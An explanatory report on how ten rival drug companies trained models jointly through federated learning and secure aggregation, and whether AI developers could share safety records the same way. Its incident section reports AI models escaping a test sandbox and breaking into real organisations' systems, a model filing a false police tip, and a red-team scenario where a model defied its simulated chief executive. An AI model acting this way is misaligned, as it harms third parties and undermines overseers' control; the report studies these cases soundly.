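# Federated learning among rival drug companies as a template for sharing AI safety data

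## What do rival drug companies share, and why compare AI developers with them?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without any party handing over its data. Researchers at Google introduced it for mobile phones. Drug companies later adopted it because they wanted better models than any of them could train alone, but none would show its laboratory results to its competitors. Ten of them trained models together between 2019 and 2022 in a project called MELLODDY. The companies that build advanced AI systems seem to have a similar problem. Each keeps private records of how its systems fail. Its rivals could use those records to build safer systems, but sharing them may also reveal valuable secrets.

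### Why one company's data are not enough

Drug companies test molecules in assays, laboratory tests that measure, for example, whether a compound blocks a protein or harms cells. Chemists also train models to predict assay results from a molecule's structure, so that they can drop poor candidates early. Mistakes at this stage are expensive later. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022), which describes the system that MELLODDY used, reports that about 90% of the drug candidates that reach clinical trials fail.

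Large drug companies have run assays for decades, but their data are still scarce relative to what there is to know. The main MELLODDY data had about 100 million measurements on some 20 million compounds and 40,000 assays. A table with a row for every compound and a column for every assay would have 800 billion cells, so the ten companies together had filled roughly one cell in 8,000. In Amsen (2026), *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, the Oxford structural biologist Frank von Delft says there is "astonishingly little data" on how drugs bind to their protein targets.

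Models that a company trains on its own share of the table are useful but weak. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that before any joint training, the MELLODDY partners' models estimated the strength of a compound's effect with R² values of 0.3 to 0.4, so the predictions accounted for 30 to 40% of the variation in the measured values.

Limited chemical coverage is a separate difficulty. Chemists can rely on a model only inside its applicability domain, the range of inputs close enough to its training data, so *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* counts wide chemical coverage among the most critical factors in a model's usefulness. Competitors hold much of the data a company lacks, and public databases are of limited help. Smajić, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *Data Exploration for Target Predictions Using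 Proprietary and Publicly Available Data Sets*, compared the in-house data of the drug company Bayer with ChEMBL, a large public collection, and found that the two cover substantially different chemistry.

### How federated learning works

The method dates from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds:

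1. A central server sends every partner a copy of the current model.
2. Each partner trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each partner returns an update, the change that its data would make to the model's numbers. The data stay where they were.
4. The server combines the updates, usually as a weighted average, and applies the result to the model.
5. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

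The aim is to find the model that minimises a weighted sum of the partners' losses:

L = Σ w_p L_p

Here L_p is the loss of partner p, which measures how far the model's predictions are from that partner's own results, and w_p is the weight given to that loss. McMahan and colleagues set each weight to the partner's share of all the data. Suppose the model's average error is 0.20 on one company's 3 million results and 0.40 on another's 1 million. The weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and L is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25, the same average error as if all 4 million results were in one database.

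The same arithmetic holds for the updates. Each partner can use its own data to compute a gradient, the small change to the model that would reduce its loss fastest. The weighted average of those gradients is the gradient of L. A server that receives only gradients therefore takes the same training step as a computer that holds all the data.

This equality holds only if the partners combine their work after every step. Phones have slow connections, so McMahan and colleagues let each device take many steps before the server averaged the results. That cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, but the averaged model only approximates what pooled training would give. Starting from the same model also matters. In one experiment, they trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples. Averaging two networks that had started from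 different random numbers gave a bad model. When both had started from the same numbers, the average did much better than either network alone on the full set of digits.

Companies can also train a joint model without federated learning, and Oldenhof and colleagues compare the options by privacy and the amount of computation they need. Copying all the data to one server and training there needs the least computation, but some or all of the partners could then access the others' results. Two cryptographic methods can give stronger privacy guarantees. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting them, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties jointly calculate a result while keeping their inputs hidden. Both need so much extra computation that they are less practical for very large data sets. Federated learning lies between these extremes.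 Oldenhof and colleagues say it provides only "a minimal required level of privacy", with an amount of computation that remains reasonable for big data.

"Minimal" is a fair description of the information an update discloses, because the update depends on the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues note that if a language model's inputs are simple lists of the words in a message, the nonzero entries in the gradient reveal exactly which words the person typed. The MELLODDY partners would take part only after adding further protection.

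*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists operational complexity and unexpected imbalances in accuracy as further drawbacks, alongside the privacy risks. Ola Engkvist, a chemist at the drug company AstraZeneca who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them. Drug companies are now trying both approaches. Eli Lilly lets other firms use its prediction models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return trains those models on the firms' data. Five companies are running a federated pilot on antibodies and similar drugs.

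### Why assay results are trade secrets

A patent gives its owner an exclusive right to an invention in exchange for publishing it. According to Oldenhof and colleagues, patents do not yet cover the vast majority of the MELLODDY data, so the companies treat the data as trade secrets and will not disclose it.

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, sets out the usual legal tests for a trade secret in its *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation*. The information must not be generally known in the trade, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Failures can qualify, and one of WIPO's examples is a failed attempt to control the adverse reactions of a substance meant as a medicine, because a competitor who learned of it could skip the same work. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) reports that American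 courts accept such claims if the company describes the information precisely enough, and that they may award "head start damages" for the advantage a rival gained by avoiding the failed experiments.

This protection ends once the information becomes generally known, and the holder has no claim against a competitor who finds the same thing independently. A company may show a secret to a partner under a confidentiality agreement without losing the secret's legal protection, so trade secret law does not by itself rule out sharing. Companies still have a commercial reason to worry, because a rival's chemists cannot forget what they have read. Companies are often unwilling to share even compounds that have failed, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that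 the partners in MELLODDY would not even let one another learn which of their structures were similar, because that information was also sensitive.

### What AI developers hold, and what they fear to reveal

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep three kinds of safety records: incidents, evaluations and red-teaming results.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, came close to causing harm, or acted outside its permitted limits. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, filed a false tip about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal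 data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The tip went to the spam folder and no detective saw it. The gap in the instructions is the valuable part of this record for other developers, because anyone who runs a model on live websites could leave the same gap.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a capture-the-flag test, for instance, the evaluators hide secret information on another machine in a network and tell the model to break in and fetch it. The resulting data include the task, a transcript of everything the model did, and whether it succeeded.

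Such transcripts can record incidents that their owner has missed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, through an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew was open. The earliest dated from April. A fourth case came to light in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found no others as serious. OpenAI's public announcement was enough to lead Anthropic to failures of its own, without a shared model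 or cryptography.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive looked at the evidence and told it to stop. Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Researchers had built the situation to provoke a conflict, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in ordinary use. The script is the useful part for other developers. Anthropic argues of similar simulations that once researchers have a concrete example of a model altering records or hiding a code change, other developers can measure the same failure in their own models and build safeguards against it.

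The most serious loss for a developer sharing such records would be its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, since anyone who has them can run or alter it. Incident reports and test transcripts do not contain weights, but a rival that wanted to test an unreleased model directly would need some form of access to it. The records are more likely to reveal training methods, because a full explanation of why a model misbehaved may have to describe how the company trained it. The American definition of a trade secret, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), is broad enough on its face to cover both weights and training methods. It includes methods, techniques, processes, programs and codes, provided that the owner guards them and they derive value from secrecy.

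Evaluation scores can also show a competitor how capable the next model will be. Even an accident report can reveal a company's unreleased models. For example, one of the three models in Anthropic's July report was an internal research prototype that the company did not plan to release.

A detailed record of how someone defeated a model's safeguards is also a set of instructions for doing it again, and the danger extends beyond the developer. When Anthropic published the false police tip and similar cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it left out the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An assay result seldom raises that problem, since it belongs to the company that ran the test.

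AI incidents can also embarrass a company, and legal trouble may follow, whereas finding that a compound harms liver cells in a dish is routine and embarrasses nobody. The Philadelphia police called Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", and the Hugging Face break-in led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Six large companies already exchange some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

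### Three questions

Whether AI developers could copy the drug companies depends on three questions, and they need separate answers.

1. Does the technique fit the data? Federated learning suits a large body of examples in a common format, from which a model can learn to predict something. The drug companies had millions of molecules, which they could all describe in the same way, and numerical results to go with them. AI safety records are often long transcripts or written accounts, and the most serious incidents are very few.

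2. Does the law allow it? Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on and what they may tell one another. A method that hides each company's raw data may ease that concern, but the companies would still be working together, and test results could reveal a rival's plans for its next product.

3. Would rivals take part honestly? Oldenhof and colleagues saw no real incentive for a drug company to corrupt the shared training, as long as it wanted a good model for itself. An AI developer that leaves its worst incident out of a common file can still read everyone else's, and the other members may never learn that the incident took place.

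## How did ten drug companies train a model together without showing each other their data?

MELLODDY, loosely short for Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery, ran from June 2019 to May 2022. According to its website, the project aimed to show that joint training would improve the companies' models "without unacceptable leaks of private information", a more modest aim than preventing all leaks. To that end, the companies removed or disguised any information the joint training didn't need at each stage.

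### Who took part and who paid

The ten drug companies were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, led the industry side. Seven other organisations built and ran the system, and Owkin's *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020) describes their roles. Owkin, a French AI company, coordinated the project and supplied the software for federated training. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, wrote the prediction software. The German firm Kubermatic set up the computing clusters, and the Substra Foundation managed technical operations. The Budapest University of Technology and Economics, the chip maker NVIDIA and the French start-up Iktos worked on privacy, training speed and machine learning for drug discovery.

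The budget was €18.4 million. *Project "MELLODDY" data sheet*, which reproduces EU records, shows an EU contribution of €8 million, all of it for Owkin, Kubermatic, Substra, Iktos and the two universities, and none for the drug companies. The companies were covering more than half of the budget, according to Borfitz (2019), in *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development*. Much of that was probably staff time. The project belonged to the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the drug industry, and companies' in-kind contributions to such projects are mostly their employees' work, according to EFPIA's *Industries contribution to IMI projects*.

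All ten companies used most of their accumulated discovery data in the joint training. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the final summary in the EU research database CORDIS, treats this as the most important measure of the project's impact.

### Preparing the data

Joint training works only if the same molecule is represented the same way at every company. Two databases may record a compound as different salts or list results in different units, and no company could check its rivals' files for mismatches. The companies therefore agreed on a written manual and a shared program, MELLODDY-TUNER, and each prepared its own data on its own premises. CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY* lists, among the project's deliverables, a new version of the manual and of the structure-processing code for each of the three yearly runs.

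Each company chose which assays to include, exported the results to a standard file format and converted the units. The program then standardised every chemical structure and turned it into a fingerprint, which is a long row of ones and zeros. Each position in the row stands for small chemical fragments that the molecule may contain. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* uses fingerprints with about 32,000 positions. The program also checked for implausible values, merged repeated measurements and dropped assays with too few results.

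Many of the models make yes-or-no predictions, so the companies had to set cut-offs. Suppose an assay measures the concentration at which a compound halves a protein's activity. Its owner might want to predict whether that concentration is below 1 micromolar and whether it is below 10 micromolar, which makes two prediction tasks out of one assay. Each company chose its own cut-offs, which together turned the 40,000 main assays into more than 100,000 tasks.

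The companies also had to hold back the same compounds for testing, without telling one another which compounds they had. If companies A and B both own a compound, and A holds it back while B trains on it, the joint model has already learned from it and A's test score will be too high. *Splitting chemical structure data sets* describes a way to assign each compound to a group using a number calculated from its standardised structure. The formula, called a hash function, produces a number that looks random but is always the same for that structure, so each company can run it alone and identical compounds will land in the same group. If the companies mix a shared secret into the input, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

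Near-identical compounds also cause trouble, because chemists make molecules in series of close relatives, and a model will look better than it is if it is tested on relatives of molecules it was trained on. Ideally the partners would compare every molecule with every other and put relatives in the same set, either training or test. Doing this secretly would require multi-party computation, which *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* expects to be too slow for millions of compounds. Faster methods sort molecules by their core structure, or use a hash that usually gives similar fingerprints the same value. Each company can apply these methods alone, and the consortium deployed code for the hash at the drug companies.

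Before uploading its data, each company deleted the chemical structures and the names and targets of its assays, leaving only the fingerprints, the test groups, the results and a list of task weights. The platform identified each assay only by a column number, and only the assay's owner had the file linking the two. This limited the damage a break-in could do, but the data were still sensitive because a fingerprint describes a molecule. Oldenhof and colleagues list fingerprints among the secrets the system had to protect.

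The companies added about 2 billion measurements from quicker tests to the 100 million main ones. Many of these tests try each compound at a single concentration. The models could train on the added measurements as extra tasks, but the companies didn't use them to score the models.

### One trunk and ten private heads

In ordinary federated learning, all partners train a model for the same task. The drug companies could not do this. Two companies may test compounds against the same protein and get different numbers because their experiments differ. *Splitting chemical structure data sets* notes that matching their assays closely would be technically difficult and would also require the companies to reveal which proteins they study and which assays they run.

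MELLODDY's answer was to divide the neural network in two. All partners train the trunk together, and each partner keeps its own head, the final part of the network, private. In the simplest version the trunk has one layer:

h = σ(W₀x)

ŷ_p = W_p h

Here x is a molecule's fingerprint and W₀ is the table of weights in the trunk. The function σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The result, h, is a list of numbers that describes the molecule in a form useful for prediction. Company p multiplies h by the weights of its own head, W_p, to get predictions ŷ_p for its own assays. All ten companies use the same W₀, but only company p has W_p.

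This can help companies whose assays differ. Suppose one company measures how well compounds pass through the gut wall, and another measures how much of a compound builds up in fatty tissue. Both results depend partly on how readily a compound dissolves in fat. If the trunk learns from both companies' data to calculate something close to that property, both heads can use it, even if neither company knows that the other's assay exists.

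This is multi-task learning, which a single company can also use across its own assays. *SparseChem* (Arany, Simm and colleagues, 2022) describes the KU Leuven software on which MELLODDY built its models. The software can handle some 30,000 tasks in one network. Almost all the cells in the table of compounds and assays are empty, so it calculates the loss only for cells that contain a measurement. A compound can therefore help train the trunk even if its owner has tested it in only one assay.

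Each training step went as follows:

1. Every company ran a small batch of its own compounds through its copy of the trunk and its private head, and compared the predictions with its laboratory results.
2. It calculated gradients for both parts of the network.
3. It applied the head's gradient immediately, inside its own account.
4. It disguised the trunk's gradient and sent it to a central server.
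5. The server added up the ten gradients and returned the total, and every company made the same change to its trunk.

The companies combined their gradients after every batch, which takes more communication than Google's method for phones but avoids that method's loss of accuracy. By default they weighted each company by its share of the data, as Google's method does. The platform could also give the companies more equal influence, but the joint model performed better with the default weighting.

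When training ended, the companies had ten different models, each made of the common trunk and one private head.

Private heads also have a drawback. hdpharm's blog post *Paper comment*, whose author took part in very early discussions of the project, calls the arrangement very secure but says it significantly limits the feedback between companies. Two companies with almost identical assays could not train one head on both sets of results. All ten companies still ended up with somewhat better models than they could train alone.

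The platform had an option that would recover some of this loss. Companies could agree to train a shared head, which the consortium called a catalogue head, for the standard safety tests that contract laboratories sell in panels to many drug companies. The existence of these tests is no secret, and everyone who buys a panel gets results from the same experiment. Only the companies that contributed results to the shared head would receive it.

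*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* points out that federated learning does not remove differences between partners in assay design or data formats. MELLODDY handled the format differences with its manual and shared code, and the private heads let the companies keep their different assay designs.

### Adding up updates that nobody can read

Each company kept its head private but had to send out its trunk updates. An attacker who obtains one company's update can usually tell whether that company trained on a particular compound. Pejó (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, adapted several attacks of this general kind to MELLODDY.

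MELLODDY protected the partners' updates with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but no single partner's update. The protocol adapted a method from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the server adds the two updates.

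Suppose three firms, A, B and C, have updates of 5, −2 and 4. A and B share a mask of 7, A and C share a mask of −3, and B and C share a mask of 10. In each pair, the firm that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True update | 5 | −2 | 4 | 7 |
| Mask for A and B | +7 | −7 | | 0 |
| Mask for A and C | −3 | | +3 | 0 |
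| Mask for B and C | | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Update with pairwise masks | 9 | 1 | −3 | 7 |
| Extra mask | +100 | +100 | +100 | 300 |
| Number sent to the server | 109 | 101 | 97 | 307 |

With only the pairwise masks, the server would receive 9, 1 and −3. None of these is a true update, but they still add up to 7.

In the ordinary protocol, the server ends up with the total. In MELLODDY, that total was a piece of the companies' joint model, which they did not want Owkin, who ran the server, to have. Each company therefore added one more mask, which was the same for all of them and unknown to the server. In the example, the server calculates 307 and sends it back. The three firms know that each of them added 100, so they subtract 300 and get 7.

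Masks this small would not hide much. If every mask lay between −10 and 10, anyone who saw A's masked value of 9 could tell that its true update was between −11 and 29. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, and draw masks from the entire range. With a limit of 1,000, for instance, −3 becomes 997. The server adds 9, 1 and 997 to get 1,007, which wraps around to 7. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains that each masked update is then indistinguishable from a random value. Updates normally contain fractions, so participants must convert them to whole numbers before masking them.

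A real update also has millions of numbers, and each needs its own masks. Sending such long lists of masks between companies would be slow, so each pair instead exchanges public keys to agree on a short secret, as *OLYMPIA* (2023) describes. Both partners feed the secret into the same random-number generator and get the same list of masks. Ten companies make 45 pairs, and each company is in nine of them, so each had to apply nine lists of masks to its update, plus the extra one.

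The masks cancel only if everybody takes part. If firm C loses its connection, the server has 9 from A and 1 from B, a total of 10, but their true updates add up to 3. The other 7 comes from the masks that A and B share with C. To deal with this, the 2016 protocol uses secret sharing, in which each participant gives the others fragments of its secrets in advance. If more than half of the participants are still connected, they can help the server remove the leftover masks. This recovery takes a lot of resources in large groups, and *DisAgg* (2026) calls it the protocol's major drawback.

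MELLODDY left out the recovery step. The companies had to stay connected in every round anyway, because if one missed a round, the others could compare the trunk's updates with and without it and perhaps trace a compound to that company. The simpler protocol was more efficient, but no round could finish unless all ten companies took part.

Homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves can also hide single updates. With homomorphic encryption, according to *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* from NIST, the American standards agency, somebody has to hold the key, refuse to decrypt any single update and never collude with the server, unless the participants split the key among themselves. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs code on data the machine's owner cannot read, but the participants have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Pairwise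 masks require neither a trusted key holder nor special hardware, which is an advantage among competitors.

### Sending only part of each update

Masking still took a lot of computation. In one test on public data, Arany and colleagues used a network with 2,000 hidden units. If each unit connects to each of 32,000 fingerprint positions, that layer alone has 64 million weights, and every company would have to mask a number for each one in every round.

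Most of those numbers are zero, because a molecule contains few of the possible fragments and one batch of data covers few of the tasks. Sending only the nonzero numbers would mean sending much less data, but a masked zero looks like any other masked number, so the companies could not tell which of their partners' numbers were nonzero. If A sent a number for a position that B left out, their mask for that position would not cancel.

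MELLODDY had all the companies use the same random selection of positions in the trunk. The companies shared a secret seed for a random-number generator, so each could work out the selection without asking the others. They masked and sent only the numbers at those positions, and left the rest of the trunk unchanged. If the selection were one position in ten, each company would send 6.4 million numbers instead of 64 million.

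The shortcut discards some useful changes along with the zeros. Oldenhof and colleagues presumed that this would reduce accuracy only a little, and they note that sending less also somewhat reduces the risk of leaks. They still list this version of secure aggregation among the options that need further work. MELLODDY's common selection is easier to build than the scheme proposed in *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021), in which every pair of participants agrees on its own random pattern of positions.

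### Who controlled the platform

Masks protect an update on its way to the server, but they cannot stop a thief from breaking into a company's storage or a programmer from adding code that sends the data elsewhere. The companies relied on separate accounts, audits and votes to deal with those risks.

Each company owned an account at Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, and cut it off from the internet before uploading its data. Only the company's own operator could enter the account. Kubermatic managed a central account that handled software versions, security keys and cost reports. Owkin, rather than any of the drug companies, managed a second central account, which held the server that added up the updates.

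The training code was sent to each company's account, where each task ran on only that company's data, and the complete model stayed there. All partners could inspect the code and see the test scores, but they couldn't see which company each score belonged to.

The "ledger" in the project's name was a shared record of everything that happened on the platform. The launch announcement, Kubermatic's *We Are Excited to Be in the Consortium Kicking Off MELLODDY* (2019), describes a private blockchain with copies at all the drug companies, so that no central authority would control the record. The companies could ask for the log after a run.

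In *IT security of the MELLODDY platform*, Dieckmann and Göller describe the audits, which their employer, Bayer, coordinated. Before each yearly run, the security firm cirosec reviewed the platform's design and code and tried to break in. The auditors had two weeks, the engineers then had two weeks to fix what the auditors had found, and a final week was set aside for retesting. The technical partners helped explain the findings, but the drug companies decided which problems needed fixing, because their data were at risk.

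Each company then consulted its own security staff and voted on whether to take part in the run. Six votes out of ten were enough to start the procedure, but all ten companies agreed to both of the first two runs, and Oldenhof and colleagues report that all partners approved the platform. The auditors reported confidentially, so outsiders have to rely on the participants' account of how serious the findings were.

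An audit covers only the code that exists at the time. In each of the first two years, the engineers found faults after the audit and had to change the software. At least three drug companies had to review every such change for security problems before it went live. Dieckmann and Göller consider this acceptable as long as the changes are small and easy to understand. The review was a weaker check than the full audit, but it also mattered for the cryptography, because the masks work only if every company's software applies them correctly. Oldenhof and colleagues assume that the partners are at worst honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn secrets from what they see. That assumption depends partly on everyone running code that others have checked.

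### What the runs took

The second yearly run lasted three months. Kubermatic reports that it moved about 714 terabytes of data and used 912,778 machine-hours, or 104 years on one machine.

The final year's run had 219 compute plans, each a complete machine-learning experiment. The computing cost $1.189 million, or about $5,400 per experiment. That total was only around 6% of the project's three-year budget.

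The companies ran so many experiments because they had four versions of the data and did not know in advance which settings would work best. They first trained models on 60% of the data and compared them on another 20%. Then they retrained with the best settings on 80% and tested those models on the remaining 20%. Finally, they trained on all the data. This left none for testing the final models, which they assumed were better because they were trained on more data.

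An experiment usually needed about 20 passes through the data, each taking 1.7 to 12.9 hours, so it lasted from a day and a half to almost eleven days. For comparison, Arany and colleagues could train a model on 420,000 compounds in two minutes on a single graphics processor, though MELLODDY had almost 50 times as many compounds. Its main bottlenecks were memory and the time it took to send updates back and forth.

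The companies first tested ideas on a simulator to avoid wasting joint runs. Each could split its own data among several simulated partners and see whether a change helped.

The secrecy rules made faults harder to fix. When something broke inside a company's account, engineers elsewhere had no access to the machine and had to guide that company's operator through the repair. The partners had to plan around different time zones, and one company's mistake could force all the others to repeat their work. Dieckmann and Göller wrote before the last audit that they were more relaxed than in the first year because everyone knew what to expect.

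## How much did the companies gain?

Joint training helped all ten MELLODDY companies, but the average improvement was small. *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023), the consortium's main results paper, reports that every company improved its yes-or-no predictions, its numerical predictions or both. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the gains were 4% for yes-or-no predictions and 2% for numerical ones. Both figures are percentages of the gap between the old score and a perfect score, so the scores themselves rose by less than the percentages suggest.

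Heyndrickx and colleagues count more than 2.6 billion data points in the data set. The main assay results make up only 100 million of these, or about 4%, and the rest is extra training material. Oldenhof and colleagues had earlier put the quick tests at about 2 billion, which leaves roughly half a billion data points unaccounted for. Some of these may come from imaging tests, in which a microscope photographs cells after treatment, since Heyndrickx and colleagues also count those as extra material.

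### What a 4% gain amounts to

Each company compared the joint model with one that it had trained on its own data alone, using compounds that it had held back from both. The gain is

gain = (s_joint − s_own) / (1 − s_own)

Here s_own is the score of the company's own model, s_joint is the score of the joint model, and 1 is a perfect score. If a company's own model scores 0.70, it is 0.30 short of perfect. A 4% gain closes 4% of that gap, or 0.012, so the joint model scores 0.712. Raising the old score itself by 4% would give 0.728.

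This measure makes easy and hard tasks comparable. A rise from 0.95 to 0.96 is usually much harder to achieve than one from 0.50 to 0.51, and it removes a fifth of the shortfall rather than a fiftieth.

The score for yes-or-no predictions was the area under the precision-recall curve. If a chemist tests compounds in order from most to least likely to be active, as predicted by the model, precision is the share of compounds tested so far that are active. Recall is the share of all the active compounds found so far. The area under the curve is the average precision across all levels of recall. The companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.712 is typical. With that rise, the chemist finds about one more active compound in every 80 tests, averaged over the list.

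Numerical predictions improved by a similar amount. Closing 2% of the remaining distance to a perfect score raises a model's R², the share of variation it accounts for, from 35% to 36.3%.

Joint training also widened the applicability domain, the range of compounds for which the models are reliable. The companies measured this with conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers for each compound instead of a single guess. It works as follows:

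1. The company sets aside some compounds with known results and records how badly the model misjudged each of them.
2. It chooses an error rate that it can accept, such as 10%.
3. For a new compound, it considers "active" and "inactive" separately. It keeps an answer unless that answer would make the model's error larger than 90% of the errors it recorded.

The remaining answers will include the right one about 90% of the time. For a compound much like those in the training data, usually only one answer remains. For an unfamiliar compound, both may remain, and the chemist learns nothing. The model's efficiency is the share of compounds for which exactly one answer remains.

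*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a median rise in efficiency of 12%, while other summaries of the project give 10%. If a model gave a single answer for 50 compounds in 100 before, a 12% gain would raise that to 56. Chemists may value this more than the gain in accuracy, because they have to run the assay whenever the model gives no usable answer. The 90% guarantee depends on the new compounds resembling the ones set aside, so it weakens when a company moves into unfamiliar chemistry.

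### Where joint training helped most

Heyndrickx and colleagues found markedly larger gains in pharmacokinetic assays and safety panels. Pharmacokinetic assays measure how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a compound. Safety panels check whether a compound also acts on proteins it should not affect, such as those that control the heartbeat.

This is probably because every drug company runs much the same tests of these kinds, on different compounds. All of them need to know whether a molecule will dissolve or disturb the heart, whereas an assay for one disease may have no counterpart at other companies. If that is right, AI developers would also gain most from pooling results of tests they all run, and less from pooling records about only one company's product. Drug companies have also applied federated learning to toxicology alone, through a system called Effiris, which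 *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* examines.

More data kept improving the models, even when it came from the quick tests, but with diminishing returns. An eleventh company with a similar collection of compounds would probably have added less than the tenth did. Companies that contributed little data tended to gain more than those that contributed a lot.

Small gains could still have been worth the money. The €18.4 million budget comes to €1.84 million for each of the ten drug companies. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that one approved cancer drug costs $595 million on average, including failed programmes. If better predictions had helped just one company avoid an expensive failure, the savings would have covered the whole budget.

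The published results cannot show whether that happened, because the companies tested the models on compounds whose results they already had. The same review ranks this kind of test as the lowest of four levels of evidence. At the second level, researchers confirm a model's predictions in the laboratory. At the third, they use the model to forecast outcomes before anyone knows them. The fourth and highest level is validation for regulators, against criteria fixed in advance.

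Even very good predictions would shorten only part of the work. Aled Edwards, head of the Structural Genomics Consortium, a public-private research body, told Amsen that inventing a medicine takes 10 to 20 years after its target is discovered. He thinks AI might cut the first year to six months.

### One structure model for five companies

A later project, using a different kind of data, reported much larger gains. Drug designers want to know exactly where a molecule sits on a protein, and the model OpenFold3 predicts this. A group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University built it as an open reconstruction of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3.

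Both models learned from public databases, which have few structures of the kind drug companies need. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive has more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug. The shortage matters because these models' accuracy strongly correlates with how similar a case is to their training data, as *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found.

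Drug companies have thousands of relevant structures in their own archives. In the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly continued training OpenFold3 on 20,167 private structures. Apheris, a Berlin company that sells software for federated learning, ran the project. Of the five drug companies, only Johnson & Johnson had taken part in MELLODDY.

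The five companies all wanted the same kind of prediction, so they could train one complete model together, without private heads. They also started from a model already trained to a high level on public data. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that the work took less than ten weeks, including almost a month of continuous training on 80 high-end graphics processors, 16 at each company.

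MELLODDY's partners had combined their updates after every batch of data. That was impractical here, because each company's update was about 2 gigabytes and the network connections were slow. The companies instead trained separately for ten steps at a time before combining their updates. Less frequent combining can reduce accuracy, as Google's work with phones had shown, but the loss need not be large. Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* describes an earlier trial in which federated training of OpenFold3 and a similar model matched training on one central computer.

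Some of MELLODDY's practical difficulties remained. The companies had to agree on a common data format and on a way to choose test structures without showing one another their own. Every round also had to wait for the slowest company, so if one company took 24 seconds longer than the rest, 100 rounds would take an extra 40 minutes. Apheris admitted a company to a training cycle only once its computers and security approvals were ready.

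The companies then tested the model on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of the training. They used two measures:

- A predicted position is correct if the drug's atoms are, on a root-mean-square average, within 2 ångströms of where experiments found them. For scale, the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.
- A predicted interface is of high quality if the distances between the drug's atoms and the protein's atoms score at least 0.8 out of 1 for accuracy.

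According to Apheris' *Insights into the unknown*, the share of correct positions rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, or about 189 more structures. The share of high-quality interfaces rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. On MELLODDY's measure, each gain closes about a quarter of the distance to a perfect score.

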